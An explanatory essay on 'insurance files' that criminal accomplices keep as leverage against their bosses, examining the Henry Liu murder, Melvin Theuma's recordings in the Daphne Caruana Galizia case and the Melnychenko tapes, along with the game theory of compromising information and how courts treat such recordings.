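# Insurance files and dead man's switches: evidence that accomplices keep against their bosses

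## What an insurance file is and why accomplices keep one

An insurance file is evidence against a boss that a subordinate keeps as protection, intending it to come out if the boss harms or abandons him. Chen Chi-li, the leader of Taiwan's largest gang, United Bamboo, made one in 1984. On 15 October of that year, two of his men shot dead Henry Liu, a Chinese-American writer and critic of Taiwan's ruling family, in the garage of his home in Daly City, California. Two days later, in Los Angeles, Chen recorded a confession naming three senior officers of Taiwan's military intelligence, and he left the tape with gang members in the United States. *FBI Looking for Links in Taiwan to Liu Killing* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reports that Chen's associates also described a second tape. Chen was believed to have secretly recorded officials in Taiwan discussing the murder, and to have brought that tape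 to America as insurance in case he was arrested when he returned to Taiwan. His associates had searched for it for months without finding it.

Police in Taiwan arrested Chen about a month after the murder, during a crackdown on gangs. While in custody, he tried to get the confession to the FBI to protect himself, according to unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Reportedly Has Tape Tying Taiwan Officials to Liu Slaying*. A military court later convicted Vice Admiral Wang Hsi-ling, the head of military intelligence, and two of his subordinates. A civilian court sentenced Chen to life in prison, and he served about six years (Taipei Times, 2007).

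It is hard to say how much the tape helped Chen. PRI's *Hollywood highlights Taiwan's White Terror* (2010) credits his recordings alone with bringing the agency's role to light. But according to Taiwan's courts, whose account is summarised in the Ninth Circuit's *Liu v. Republic of China* (1989), officials learned of the admiral's part from Chen himself while interrogating him about something else. That account deserves some caution, because Taiwan's government had an interest in seeming to have found the culprit unaided. But the judge who spared Chen a death sentence gave Chen's confession to investigators as the reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Taiwan Gangsters Guilty in Liu Killing, Get Life Terms* (1985).

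### The accomplice's problem

The boss in a case like this, or principal, is the person or system that gives the orders and gains from the crime or the secret. An accomplice knowingly carries out, arranges or covers up the principal's wrongdoing. An intermediary stands between the principal and the act, and may not know what he is part of. Chen was both an accomplice and an intermediary. Wang agreed that Liu should be "given a lesson", and Chen offered to see to it and recruited the gunmen.

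A principal and his accomplice need each other until the crime is done. After that, the accomplice is a witness who could help convict the principal. Prosecutors often trade leniency for testimony, so the principal has reason to fear that a frightened or underpaid accomplice will talk, and killing him would remove that risk. The accomplice can work this out too. He may promise silence, and the principal may promise money, a lawyer and safety, but neither can sue over a broken promise without confessing to the crime.

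A slower danger is that the boss abandons the accomplice. Tung Kuei-sen, one of the two gunmen, fled to Brazil, where police caught him almost a year later. Brazil extradited him to the United States, and a federal court in New York sentenced him to 20 years in a heroin case before California tried him for the murder. In the Los Angeles Times article *Chinese Writer's Murder*, his lawyer said that Tung had believed he was doing his government's bidding and "was left twisting slowly, slowly in the wind". As far as is known, Tung had nothing he could use to make anyone in Taipei help him.

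An insurance file gives the principal a reason not to kill the accomplice. Killing him would destroy evidence that exists only in his memory, but if he has left a copy somewhere the principal cannot reach, killing him may cause its release. The file may also incriminate its keeper, as Chen's taped confession to arranging a murder did, and a keeper who would be convicted too can hardly release it over a late payment.

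Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics, described the same problem from the other side. He imagined a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but expects him to go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise not to, and both men would be better off if he kept the promise, but nothing would hold him to it once he was free. Schelling suggested that the prisoner give his captor a secret that could be used to blackmail him. If he has already done something that would serve, he can confess it. If not, he can do something of the kind in front of his captor, "to create the bond that will ensure his silence". The passage is usually cited from Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, but it dates back to a 1956 article, which the Nobel Prize (2005) background paper treats as his earliest major contribution.

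In a discussion of promises, Schelling points out that the "right" to be sued is useful to a company because a lender will deal with a borrower he can take to court. Criminals lack that right, so they need some other way to make their promises credible.

The sociologists Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, trace the idea of binding people with compromising information to this kidnapper. They find the same problem wherever people would gain by cooperating but distrust one another and cannot or will not use the law, as with robbers who have loot to divide, politicians owed a future favour, and adulterers who fear that a lover may turn to blackmail. The bond is easy to enforce because whoever holds the secret has only to inform the police, the party or the spouse, who then do the punishing. It works only if these enforcers are likely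 to act once they hear the secret and unlikely to discover it by themselves, since revealing what they already know is no threat. By the second condition, Chen's confession lost most of its hold over Wang on the day Taiwanese investigators learned of the admiral's role, however they learned it.

The prisoner differs from Chen in giving up his own secret to win the kidnapper's trust. The keeper of an insurance file takes the principal's secret, usually without asking, because he does not trust the principal. This gives him the same kind of hold over the principal that the kidnapper gains over the prisoner, but the principal never agreed to it and may not know about it.

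### Four parts that have to work

The first part of an insurance file is the record itself. Chen's taped confession was his own account, and Wang could deny it, as he did. At the military trial, the admiral admitted casually agreeing that Chen should "give a lesson" to Liu but denied ordering a killing, according to the newspaper report *Military Trial in Liu Murder Opens; Suspects Trade Charges*. Chen's second tape, if it existed, was a secret recording of the conversation and would have let a court hear what the officials had said.

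On appeal, after he had been sentenced to life, Chen changed his testimony to match Wang's version and told the court that he had accused the admiral "out of anger". A lawyer for Liu's widow thought he was lying to protect others, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Liu Killer Alters His Story, ‘Clears’ Intelligence Chief*. A tape kept in America preserves the original accusation even if the speaker, jailed in his boss's country, later changes his story, though the retraction still weakens the tape as evidence.

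The second part is storage. If the keeper holds the only copy, the principal may find it, so the keeper usually needs a custodian, a third party who stores a copy or part of the key to one. Chen's custodians were gang contacts in Houston, and CAFE's *The Silencing of Henry Liu* reports that his allies passed the tape to the FBI. Chen had also kept a notebook or diary, which police in Taiwan obtained in November 1984. Jerome Cohen, the law professor who represented Liu's widow, called it the most important piece of evidence in the case and asked, on the day the military trial opened, why the authorities had not produced it. The copy of the tape in the United States came out within a few months, but the state whose officers were accused held the notebook and had not released it.

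The next element is the trigger, the event that signals the file's release. Chen's trigger was arrest, and people released the file. A keeper who doubts that his friends will act, or that he will be able to reach them, may want a dead man's switch, an arrangement that releases the file when the keeper dies, falls into custody or stops checking in. The name comes from controls on trains and machinery that stop the machine when the operator lets go. A switch can be software that sends out documents when its owner fails to enter a password, or a lawyer with a sealed envelope and instructions to open it if the weekly telephone call does not come. An insurance file can exist without a switch, as Chen's seems to have done, but then someone has to decide to publish it, and that person may be frightened, bribed or unsure whether the moment has come.

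The last part, and the easiest to neglect, is telling the principal about the file. Evidence he does not know about can ruin him afterwards but gives him no reason to hold back beforehand. It is unclear whether Chen ever told Wang that a tape existed, or whether telling Wang would have been enough, since the warning has to reach someone who can call off the harm. Taiwan's courts found that Wang never had the courage to report the affair to his superiors. If that is right, the people behind the crackdown in which Chen was arrested may not have known that arresting him would hurt them.

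### Blackmail, whistleblowing and kompromat

Whether a tape is an insurance file depends on how its keeper uses it. A blackmailer threatens to release it unless he is paid, while the keeper of an insurance file asks the principal to leave him alone. In practice the two are hard to separate, because accomplices also want what the principal promised them, such as money for a lawyer or support for their families in their absence. If an accomplice mentions the file while asking for these things, the reminder is hard to tell from a threat, and the two sides may sincerely disagree about which it was. Melvin Theuma, the confessed middleman in the 2017 murder of the Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia, secretly recorded Yorgen Fenech, the man he named as its organiser. According to The Shift News' *Verdict* (2026), Fenech, whom a jury acquitted by eight votes to one in September 2026, presented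 himself at trial as a victim of Theuma's blackmail.

Unlike a whistleblower, who discloses at once to stop the wrongdoing or inform the public, the keeper of an insurance file needs the secret to stay secret, because he can't threaten to release what is already out. A file that works therefore hides the crime, which counts against seeing these files as a check on powerful people. If Chen's tape had protected him perfectly, no one outside the plot would have heard it, and the admiral would have kept his post.

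Bosses collect evidence too. Gambetta and Przepiorka describe criminal and political organisations that ask novices to confess to a crime or commit one before they can join, partly to test their nerve and partly to have something to use against them later. They give a tamer example in Skull and Bones, a student society at Yale, which has required new members to disclose a deeply embarrassing secret. Compromising information held over a person to control him is usually called *kompromat*, a Russian word. In these cases the recruiter holds it over the recruit, which keeps him obedient as well as quiet, whereas an accomplice holds an insurance file over his boss. Both can exist at once, and an accomplice who has been through such an initiation starts at a disadvantage that his own file may only partly make up.

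### Who keeps them

The keeper of an insurance file may be a criminal accomplice, an insider in an organisation or a leaker of state secrets. These keepers face quite different dangers.

The worst outcome for a criminal accomplice is death, and he can't easily ask the police for help because he would have to admit his own part in the crime. But his file is a real threat to his boss, because police and prosecutors would have strong reason to pursue the boss if it came out.

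An insider's danger is more often that his superiors will let him take the blame. In the Liu case, Wang ordered one officer, Hu Yi-min, to obtain the agency's information file on Liu, and another, Chen Hu-men, to deliver it to the gang leader. Both said in court that they had known of no intent to harm Liu, and both went to prison, on shorter sentences than Wang's. An insider in that position would want proof of what his chief told him and what his chief left out. Most insiders work for a company or a ministry and are not implicated in a murder. They risk dismissal, a lawsuit or prosecution for taking documents, and in many countries they can also turn to courts and whistleblower laws, so a secret file is not their only option and not always the wisest.

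The government can lawfully arrest a leaker of state secrets, pursue him abroad and treat his insurance file as a second crime. A gangster's file relies on an outside enforcer, but no police force will punish the state for the leaker, so his threat rests on the damage that publication would do to the government's reputation or its intelligence work. Others may welcome that damage. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who exposed the surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency, reportedly gave encrypted copies of his documents to several people who would receive the key if he died in suspicious circumstances. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected, in remarks that appear in Techdirt's *Snowden's 'Dead Man's Switch' May Just Make Him A Bigger Target*, that somebody might kill Snowden to get the documents released.

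## A complete case: the middleman in the Daphne Caruana Galizia murder

Melvin Theuma's recordings of Yorgen Fenech went through almost every stage an insurance file can. Theuma let Fenech know they existed, refused to destroy them and handed them to the police. Almost seven years later, a jury listened to them before it acquitted Fenech.

A car bomb killed Daphne Caruana Galizia, Malta's best-known investigative journalist, near her home on 16 October 2017. That December the police arrested Vincent Muscat and the brothers George and Alfred Degiorgio, and all three later admitted to the murder. Theuma, a taxi driver who also ran an illegal lottery and lent money, says he hired them on behalf of Fenech, heir to a family business of hotels and casinos. The two had met through horse racing, and Theuma's taxis worked outside the Hilton that Fenech's family owned. In Theuma's account, which Bouvart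 and Michel retell in *The unswept corners of Daphne’s murder*, Fenech told him in the spring of 2017 that he wanted the journalist killed, and Theuma received an envelope with €150,000 for the killers. Fenech has always denied any part in the murder.

### Why he recorded

Theuma started recording in 2018, after the murder, so he has no tape of anyone ordering it. By then Vincent Muscat had begun to talk to the police. The Shift News reported that Theuma told a court he was afraid the three men in custody would confess or get bail, and that he would be blamed for the crime.

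Theuma was also afraid of dying. According to MaltaToday's *Caruana Galizia murder compilation*, he testified that he threw away food and wine Fenech gave him in case they were poisoned, and that he pulled out of a trip to France at the last minute because Fenech was paying for it. He also testified that Fenech assured him nobody would harm him.

Johann Cremona, then Fenech's business partner, provides some support for this. He became involved after the murder and spent many hours trying to calm Theuma down. He told the jury in 2026 that Theuma feared two men, Fenech and Keith Schembri, who was the prime minister's chief of staff at the time. Theuma repeatedly said that they would get rid of him and let everything fall on him, according to The Shift News (2026). Cremona could only repeat what Theuma had told him, and he also described Theuma as paranoid. Still, his testimony is evidence that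 Theuma talked this way before his arrest, when he had no pardon to justify. It doesn't establish whether anyone meant to kill him.

Theuma also saw the tapes as a way to get a pardon. He told the court that he had been thinking of one before the police came for him, and that he had a better chance than Vincent Muscat "because I had recordings that would pin the mastermind" (Lovin Malta, *Melvin Theuma Pressured To Destroy Crucial Tapes Three Weeks Before Arrest*). This conflicted with his first use for the tapes, since a pardon would require handing them over. Theuma may have held both ideas at once, or he may have moved from the first to the second as arrest came closer. He gave this testimony after he had received the pardon, so hindsight may have shaped his account of planning for it.

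Keith Arnaud, the lead investigator, told the jury that Theuma recorded most of the tapes in conversation with Fenech. Others were of Cremona, who didn't know he was being recorded. Some came from a dictaphone hidden in a sock, according to the newsletter *The Murder, the Ice Cream Box, and the Man Who Walked Free* (continentalwire, 2026). Theuma also kept screenshots of messages, and said on one of the tapes that without them and the recordings he would have had nothing to show.

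### Who knew about the tapes

Theuma told both Fenech and Cremona that he had secret recordings, which Lovin Malta describes as leverage in case anyone planned to kill him. The Shift News (2026) reported that Edwin Brincat, an older friend and mentor known as il-Ġojja, told the jury he had advised Theuma to tell Fenech. Fenech therefore knew that the tapes of him existed, whereas it remains very uncertain whether the people incriminated by Chen Chi-li's evidence knew about it.

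Other people knew about the recordings too. Lawrence Cutajar, then Malta's police commissioner, has admitted asking Brincat where they might be. He says he wanted them only for the investigation. Cremona claimed that Theuma had played some of them to Cutajar and that Cutajar had passed on a warning about a money-laundering inquiry. Cutajar denies ever knowing Theuma or taking money. Malta's security service had tapped calls in which Brincat advised Theuma on what to record, so anyone there who listened could also have learned of the recordings.

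It is much less clear who held copies. Brincat told the jury he had feared someone would seize and destroy the tapes, which suggests he didn't think a safe duplicate existed. According to Lovin Malta's *Yorgen Fenech Has A Damning Copy Of Melvin Theuma Recording*, Fenech's lawyers appeared at one hearing to have a Theuma recording that was missing from the prosecution's set, so at least one file had spread further than the police knew. But no known testimony describes anyone keeping a full set for Theuma, or anyone he had asked to publish the tapes if he died, so he seems to have had no dead man's switch. If someone had killed him and reached his hiding place before the police did, the evidence might have been lost. Fenech may not have known that, and a boss's beliefs about copies can matter as much as whether they exist.

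### The pressure to destroy them

Three to four weeks before the arrest, Cremona urged Theuma to get rid of the recordings, in a conversation that Theuma was also recording. He asked how Theuma had made the tapes and where they were. He said that the police were using the money-laundering inquiry as a pretext to get the recordings, and that Europol, the European Union's police agency, would bring equipment to find them. He also said that Fenech would pay any fine. Theuma told the court that he knew the two men were lying, and said, "As if I would ever destroy those recordings!"

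Some of what Cremona told Theuma was true. The police commissioner did want the tapes, and Theuma himself says that Europol came. Cremona told the jury that in these talks he often bluffed, exaggerated or said whatever he thought would stop Theuma from spiralling. He admitted that he had not wanted Theuma to go to the police because he feared losing everything. When Lovin Malta reported on the tape, Cremona was not under investigation for the plot or for any cover-up.

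There is less direct evidence that Fenech himself wanted the tapes gone. On 13 November 2019, the day before the arrest, an account that police attribute to him sent Theuma a message: "Be 100% sure that you have everything clean." Theuma answered that there was nothing. The messages Bouvart and Michel quote mention telephone numbers but not recordings. Theuma told the jury that Fenech had advised him to clear out both the lottery material and the recordings about the murder, The Shift News reported. On one of Theuma's tapes, Fenech asks whether Theuma's phone backs up its WhatsApp messages and says that if it does, this "is not very good for you."

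### The ice cream tub and the pardon

In the last exchanges that prosecutors showed the jury, Fenech told Theuma that "it will happen on Saturday". According to continentalwire, the police had planned to arrest Theuma on a Saturday, the day of his weekly lottery draw, but arrested him early because he began moving things out on Thursday 14 November. If both accounts are right, someone had told Fenech the planned date.

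Theuma was carrying an ice cream tub that held phones, photographs and three USB drives when officers from the Economic Crimes Unit stopped him near his apartment. In a handwritten note, all in capitals, he said that he had been the middleman and was giving the police this proof "so that you will know who hired me and paid for the bomb". Bouvart and Michel write that he had sworn not to open the tub until a senior investigator was in front of him. That was sensible, because many people in and around the police seemed to know about his tapes. But the scheme then depended on Theuma being alive and holding the tub when the right officer arrived.

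On 19 November the prime minister, Joseph Muscat, said he would recommend a pardon for Theuma in return for his evidence. Before dawn the next day the armed forces intercepted Fenech's yacht as it left Malta. His lawyers say he never tried to escape. Theuma received his pardon on 25 November, eleven days after his arrest, and Schembri resigned the next day. Prosecutors charged Fenech on 30 November. Fenech had also asked for a pardon, but the government refused.

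Police told Brincat that Theuma would lose his pardon if he turned out to have lied, and that the state could then use his own evidence against him as the middleman. This gave Theuma a strong reason to tell the truth, but also a reason never to take back anything he had already told police, true or not. A defence lawyer can use that second reason to challenge his credibility.

### What the jury heard

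Fenech's trial for complicity in the murder and criminal association opened on 1 July 2026, before Judge Edwina Grima and nine jurors. MaltaToday had noted earlier, in *Caruana Galizia murder*, that the evidence against him rested primarily on Theuma's testimony. Prosecutors played the tapes while Theuma explained from the witness stand what they meant and who was who.

Much of the sound was poor. There were no official transcripts, and the defence objected repeatedly when prosecutors suggested what a speaker had said. The judge eventually let the jurors listen to parts through headphones, The Shift News reported.

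In one of the clearer passages, Theuma told Fenech that he and Schembri should make sure any evidence the Degiorgio brothers might produce was destroyed, and Fenech replied, "Of course." Jurors also heard that Fenech offered to get a phone with a foreign SIM card to Alfred Degiorgio in prison. On a tape that prosecutors had played at an earlier hearing, Theuma reassured Fenech that the trail would lead only to Theuma himself, and Fenech answered that whoever arranges such an affair is in less trouble than whoever carries it out.

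Theuma had to interpret other passages. When Fenech spoke of "my friend" or "that guy", Theuma identified the man as Schembri. MaltaToday's *Melvin Theuma was told freemasons had to pay €100,000* reports that, at a hearing before the trial, Theuma said the name "Fredu" on one tape referred to Fenech telling him to have Alfred Degiorgio get on with the murder. The magistrate at that hearing admonished Theuma for confusing testimony and warned him about perjury. A listener who didn't trust Theuma would have had to set those passages aside.

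Even the clear passages on the tapes do not contain an order to kill. They are good evidence that Fenech followed the investigation closely and wanted it to fail. Bouvart and Michel wrote in 2020 that helping to erase evidence in a murder case was not a criminal offence in Malta. In any case, the jury had to decide whether Fenech was complicit in the murder. A man who had commissioned the killing would talk as Fenech did on the tapes, but so might a man who had known about it beforehand and feared that the police would blame him. Fenech's defence was close to the second explanation.

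The jurors also heard a competing story from the bombers. George Degiorgio, already serving 40 years for the murder, was among the convicted men who named a former minister and a former chief of staff, according to *Hitmen Name Former Minister and Chief of Staff* by OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters. He admitted he had deliberately withheld the full story from investigators earlier. The prosecution had produced evidence pointing to Fenech, but when asked who had paid his lawyers, Degiorgio said the money "came from heaven".

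### Insurance or blackmail

Fenech testified for four days. He admitted discussing the murder but denied commissioning it or paying for it. He told the jury that he had given Theuma €50,000 to stop the murder and about €400,000 later. He said he was a victim of Theuma's blackmail, his own loyalty to Schembri and his cocaine addiction. He named Schembri as the organiser but, according to continentalwire, conceded that he had heard this from Theuma and never from Schembri himself.

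The Shift News (2026) reports that Arnaud told the jury Fenech had already made the blackmail claim to the police after his arrest in November 2019. That he made it so early counts a little in its favour, though a guilty man would have an equally good reason to do the same.

Theuma's recordings gave the claim some support. In his recorded conversations with Cremona, he repeatedly threatened to expose Fenech and complained that Fenech had stopped answering his calls. He also wanted money from Schembri, and Cremona told him he should get €100,000, not €50,000, The Shift News reported. He sounded desperate, saying that he was in danger, that he spent his days crying in his car, and that it would be better if they killed him. He knew he was recording, so his words were less spontaneous than they sound, but a man staging his own innocence would be unlikely to leave in the threats.

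Both sides had an explanation for the €400,000. Prosecutors argued that Fenech was funding the cover-up, and that some of the money went on the Degiorgio brothers' lawyers. Cremona testified that Theuma claimed to be making regular payments to the brothers in prison and then getting the money back from Fenech. Theuma put the brothers' total at €350,000, including what they received after the murder. If €150,000 of that was the original fee, the later payments come to about €200,000, half of what Fenech says he handed over. The figures are too imprecise to show whether the rest went on Theuma's expenses or whether he kept a good share of it.

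Theuma may have been blackmailing Fenech and Fenech may still have ordered the murder, since people with something to hide are the easiest to blackmail. But to convict, the jury had to be sure that Fenech had done more than know about the plot, and for that it relied heavily on Theuma.

### The coaching dispute

Brincat had also helped Theuma with the recordings. In calls that the security service tapped weeks or months before the arrest, he told Theuma to say Fenech's name when talking to him, so that it would be audible on the tape. He also told Theuma to mention Kenneth Camilleri, a security officer attached to the prime minister's office, and to use the word *qabbadtni*, "you recruited me". The police believed that one of these calls came just before Theuma went to meet Fenech.

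When Arnaud and a colleague played the calls to Brincat after Theuma's arrest, they asked him, "Do you want us to say that you framed Yorgen Fenech?" They also offered him a more innocent explanation, that he was advising a friend and that recording a conversation after the murder broke no law. Brincat refused to answer, according to MaltaToday's *MSS taps have Ġojja coaching Melvin Theuma on Fenech recording*.

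The kinder explanation is partly reasonable, since anyone gathering evidence on tape has to get names spoken aloud, and police officers give much the same advice to informers who wear a wire. Coaching Theuma also could not control what Fenech said. But it could lead Theuma to make accusations that Fenech would either contradict or let pass, and silence on a muffled tape is hard to interpret. This problem came up at one of the earlier hearings, when a magistrate asked Theuma whether Fenech had ever denied Schembri's involvement when Theuma hinted at it. The Shift News reported that she got no direct reply. "He never told me that Schembri was involved," Theuma said.

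Theuma testified that Fenech had coached him on what to say to Cremona, in conversations meant to mislead investigators who might be tapping their phones. Cremona told the jury that much of what he himself had said was bluff. So, according to sworn testimony, each of the three main speakers on the tapes sometimes spoke for effect. Fenech accepted that he had talked about the murder but disputed what the talk meant. A later section covers a different defence, denying that a recording is genuine.

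### Schembri's denials

Theuma's file also contained evidence about people other than Fenech. He gave the police a photograph of himself with Schembri in the prime minister's office, taken within days of when he hired the bombers, and a contract for a government job that he never had to do. In one of the recordings he boasted that "they only made one mistake" and that he had recorded them, "with Keith Schembri and everything".

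His sworn evidence was much weaker. He told a court that he could not confirm on oath that Schembri was involved in the murder, according to the title of MaltaToday's *‘I can’t confirm Keith Schembri’s involvement in the murder on oath.’* Continentalwire reports that he admitted under cross-examination at the trial that he had once lied about Schembri's role.

Schembri denies any involvement. He has testified that he never passed sensitive information about the case to Fenech and that he didn't know about Theuma's government job. Fenech says he received a letter through their shared doctor that set out a script for blaming someone else. Schembri has testified that he neither wrote nor sent it. The police have not charged him in connection with the murder or the leaks.

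### The verdict and the appeal

On 2 September 2026, after 55 days, the jury found Fenech not guilty on both charges by eight votes to one, when six votes would have been enough. Judge Grima had warned the jurors not to be distracted by references to third parties, including Schembri, which she described as part of the defence case.

Maltese juries give no reasons, so nobody can say how much the tapes influenced the verdict. Matthew Caruana Galizia, the journalist's eldest son, thinks other things went wrong. In *Syn zavražděné novinářky*, an interview with a Czech news site, he said that the jury had certainly been influenced, and that the judge had made an honest mistake by not letting jurors hear that Fenech once sought a pardon. Police later arrested and questioned several people connected with the jury, including three jurors, over social media posts and a suspicion that one juror had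 a phone while sequestered, according to Reuters' *Malta attorney general appeals blogger murder trial verdict*. Police released them on bail without charge, and at least three jurors have since learned that they will not be charged, continentalwire reports.

The Attorney General appealed on 22 September, alleging serious irregularities and challenging rulings by Judge Grima. The law limits the appeal to legal points, so it can't simply ask the judges to weigh the tapes again. Illum's *Il-Qorti tagħti għaxart ijiem oħra lid-difiża ta’ Yorgen Fenech* explains that the three-judge Court of Criminal Appeal could order a trial before a new jury, or leave the acquittal standing despite finding a legal error if the error caused no substantial miscarriage of justice.

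In mid-November the court had still not reached the substance of the appeal. Fenech's lawyers had asked Chief Justice Mark Chetcuti to step aside because he had sat on an earlier constitutional case in which the court called Arnaud's evidence consistent and credible. Illum's *Yorgen Fenech jitlob li l-Prim Imħallef ma jismax l-appell tal-Avukat Ġenerali* reported that the prosecution objected. A ruling was due on 10 December, according to continentalwire.

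### The hitman's testimony

A year earlier, in 2025, another Maltese jury found Robert Agius and Jamie Vella guilty, also by eight to one, of complicity in the same murder. The prosecution built its case largely on the testimony of another accomplice, Vincent Muscat, according to MaltaToday's *Maksar gang found guilty of supplying bomb that killed Daphne Caruana Galizia*. Muscat identified Agius and his brother as the suppliers of the bomb. He had made a deal with the state in 2021 for a reduced sentence and a pardon, and the defence attacked the pardon as politically motivated. The same jury acquitted Agius, by six to three, of complicity in the earlier murder of a lawyer, Carmel Chircop, although Muscat's evidence covered that crime too.

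The two trials count against the idea that recordings make an accomplice's word much more convincing. They can't establish that the tapes hurt the case against Fenech, because the juries, defendants and judicial rulings were different. Muscat had to persuade jurors that he was telling the truth about men he had dealt with. Theuma had to do that and also explain his threats to expose Fenech, his demands for money, a tapped call about which words to get on tape, and the hundreds of thousands of euros he had taken from the accused. Most of this came to light because he or the security service had recorded it.

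The tapes probably helped Theuma with the state. Muscat had asked for a pardon earlier, and Theuma and Cremona can be heard discussing its rejection. Muscat's eventual deal still left him with a prison sentence, while Theuma had a full pardon within eleven days. Another possible reason is that a middleman who can name a client is more useful to prosecutors than a hitman who can name a supplier. But Theuma had expected the tapes to make the difference, and later events are consistent with that.

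### What Theuma gained and what Fenech lost

Theuma is alive and free. He owes his freedom largely to the pardon, and so in good part to the tapes. His survival up to November 2019 is harder to credit to them. Fenech knew about the recordings and nobody harmed Theuma, but that could be because the tapes deterred Fenech or because he never meant any harm. Fenech did not cut Theuma off for good, and offered him money for a property after a bank loan fell through. Neither man's conduct shows which explanation is right, and one case is not enough to establish when such a threat protects the person who holds it.

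Theuma still feared being poisoned or murdered after he told Fenech about the tapes. In July 2020, while under police protection and a day before he was due to testify, he tried to kill himself. He survived with damaged vocal cords. A note by his hospital bed expressed hope that Daphne's children would forgive him.

Fenech was under arrest within six days of Theuma opening the tub, and he spent more than five years in prison and almost a year and a half on bail before his trial began. The file led to those years in prison but not to a conviction, and if Fenech did not order the murder, a frightened accomplice's recordings put an innocent man in prison. Either way, someone deciding whether to harm a man who keeps such tapes would have to consider the risk of arrest and detention as well as any eventual verdict.

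## What makes a record dangerous to the boss

A record is most dangerous when it clearly identifies the boss, captures him giving an order rather than just knowing the people who carried it out, and leaves him no believable way to disown it. Theuma had hours of recordings of Fenech discussing the murder investigation, but none of Fenech ordering a murder. Gambetta and Przepiorka's two conditions for a binding secret also apply here. The authorities must not already know what the record shows, and they must be willing to act on it.

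A record can fall short on one of these points and still do a lot of damage, as Theuma's tapes did to Fenech.

### Ledgers, tapes, photographs, messages and objects

| Record | What ties it to the boss | What it can show | How he can disown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Names or initials beside payments | A pattern of payments over years | The keeper wrote it and could have invented entries |
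| Audio | His voice | An order, if he gives one aloud | Someone forged it, or he was bluffing |
| Photograph | His face | A meeting, sometimes with a date and place | The meeting was innocent |
| Messages | His account or number | Exact words and times | Someone else used the phone, or faked the screenshot |
| Physical object | Fingerprints, DNA or a serial number | That he owned or handled it | Someone planted or stole it |

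A ledger is usually in the keeper's own handwriting, so it needs support from banks or from the people who received the money. The accounts Luis Bárcenas kept as treasurer of Spain's People's Party were in his own handwriting. Photographs seldom show more than that two people knew each other. Theuma's picture with Schembri could not show what the two men talked about.

A second copy of a message may survive on the other person's phone. An object such as a marked envelope or a weapon is harder to forge than a file, but the keeper can't copy it. Of the five kinds of record, audio is the most likely to capture a spoken order, and most of the keepers described so far relied on it.

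Prosecutors can use one kind of record to fill gaps in another. At Donald Trump's 2024 trial in New York, they used text messages, audio recordings, notes and other material to illustrate the scheme they alleged, according to ABC News' *Cohen returning to the stand for more testimony*. Whether a record tells the authorities something new, and whether they will act on it, depends more on the time and the country than on the record's format.

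### The Melnychenko recordings

In November 2000, the headless body of Georgiy Gongadze, a journalist who had disappeared in September, turned up near the Ukrainian town of Tarashcha. Also in November, Mykola Melnychenko, one of President Leonid Kuchma's bodyguards, released recordings that he said he had made in the president's office with a digital dictaphone hidden under a sofa. He made them public instead of holding them over Kuchma, so they did not work as an insurance file, but few secret recordings of a boss have been tested as much.

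The recordings run to more than 700 hours, according to the Council of Europe rapporteur's report, *Investigation of crimes allegedly committed by high officials during the Kuchma rule* (Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger 2008). Less than twenty minutes of what had come out by then concerned Gongadze. On at least five occasions in June and July 2000, voices that appear to be those of Kuchma and three senior officials discuss what to do about him. They talk of "crushing" him, "taking care of" him and "throwing him to the Chechens". This is more menacing than Admiral Wang's wish to see Henry Liu "given a lesson", but in both cases a lawyer can say that an angry man was venting and that nobody was supposed to kill anyone.

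Ukraine's prosecutors at first called the tapes fabrications. In January 2001 the general prosecutor announced that investigators had found an "underground laboratory" in the flat of an opposition aide, with recordings of politicians that someone could have spliced together. The accusation implied that the opposition had framed the president for a murder and perhaps committed it, but prosecutors never charged the aide.

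The experts disagreed, partly because they were testing different things. CBS News' *Ukraine Tape Analysis Inconclusive* reported in 2001 that the International Press Institute in Vienna, working for a parliamentary committee, could not establish with absolute certainty that the tapes were authentic. The institute's experts told the committee that nobody could rule out manipulation of digital recordings to the standard a criminal court needs, but that it was highly unlikely anyone had doctored so many hours. They suggested comparing the conversations with later events, and the committee confirmed many passages this way.

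In 2002 Bruce Koenig, a former FBI audio examiner, found no trace of editing in the copies of the recordings he received, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute. The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that the conversations he tested concerned Gongadze, while Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger writes that they concerned the sale of radar equipment to Iraq. In 2004 a forensic institute in Kyiv declared the recordings a doctored copy with unrecognisable voices. Three days later the prosecutors admitted that the institute had tested copies.

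Melnychenko still had the originals and the recorder. He told Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger that he hesitated to hand them to Ukrainian prosecutors without foreign experts there to rule out foul play. The prosecutors agreed in 2005 to involve American experts, then took almost three years to send Washington the formal request. She concluded that two successive general prosecutors had not done everything they could. Melnychenko's caution was reasonable, but it also gave anyone who called the tapes fake a good argument, because he was the person best able to disprove that claim and he was withholding the evidence.

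The US government judged the radar recording authentic without waiting for the originals and cancelled $55 million of aid to Ukraine. Kuchma's chief of staff replied that Washington had no evidence for so firm a conclusion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversy Widens Over Ukraine Tapes*. The American government cared about arms for Iraq and acted on that part of the tapes. In Kyiv, Kuchma could dismiss the general prosecutor. Svyatoslav Piskun, who held the post in 2003, said he was dismissed by decree within hours of telling Kuchma that his team had arrested a police general over the murder.

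After the Orange Revolution of 2004 brought Kuchma's opponents to power, a court convicted three police officers of killing Gongadze, but the search for whoever had ordered the killing made little progress. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger thought that political interference had continued, to keep attention on the killers and away from the organisers.

### How the courts treated an illegal recording

Prosecutors finally charged Kuchma in March 2011 with an abuse of power that led to the murder. Ukraine's constitution forbids basing an accusation on unlawfully obtained evidence, and the Security Service asked the Constitutional Court to interpret that rule in connection with the case, according to *Ukraine*, by the law firm CMS. The court's decision on 20 October effectively ruled out the tapes as evidence against Kuchma, according to *Constitutional Court judgement could destroy case against Kuchma*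 (2011), published by the Ukrainian human-rights group KHPG.

On 14 December a district court in Kyiv dismissed the charges. It found that the tapes were in effect the only grounds for the case, KHPG reported, and that Melnychenko had obtained them illegally, according to RFE/RL's *Ukraine Drops Murder Case Against Ex-President Kuchma* (2011). Kuchma had described them to an interviewer as "illegal, falsified", the Kyiv Post reported. The illegality was enough to end the case, so the court never settled whether the tapes were genuine.

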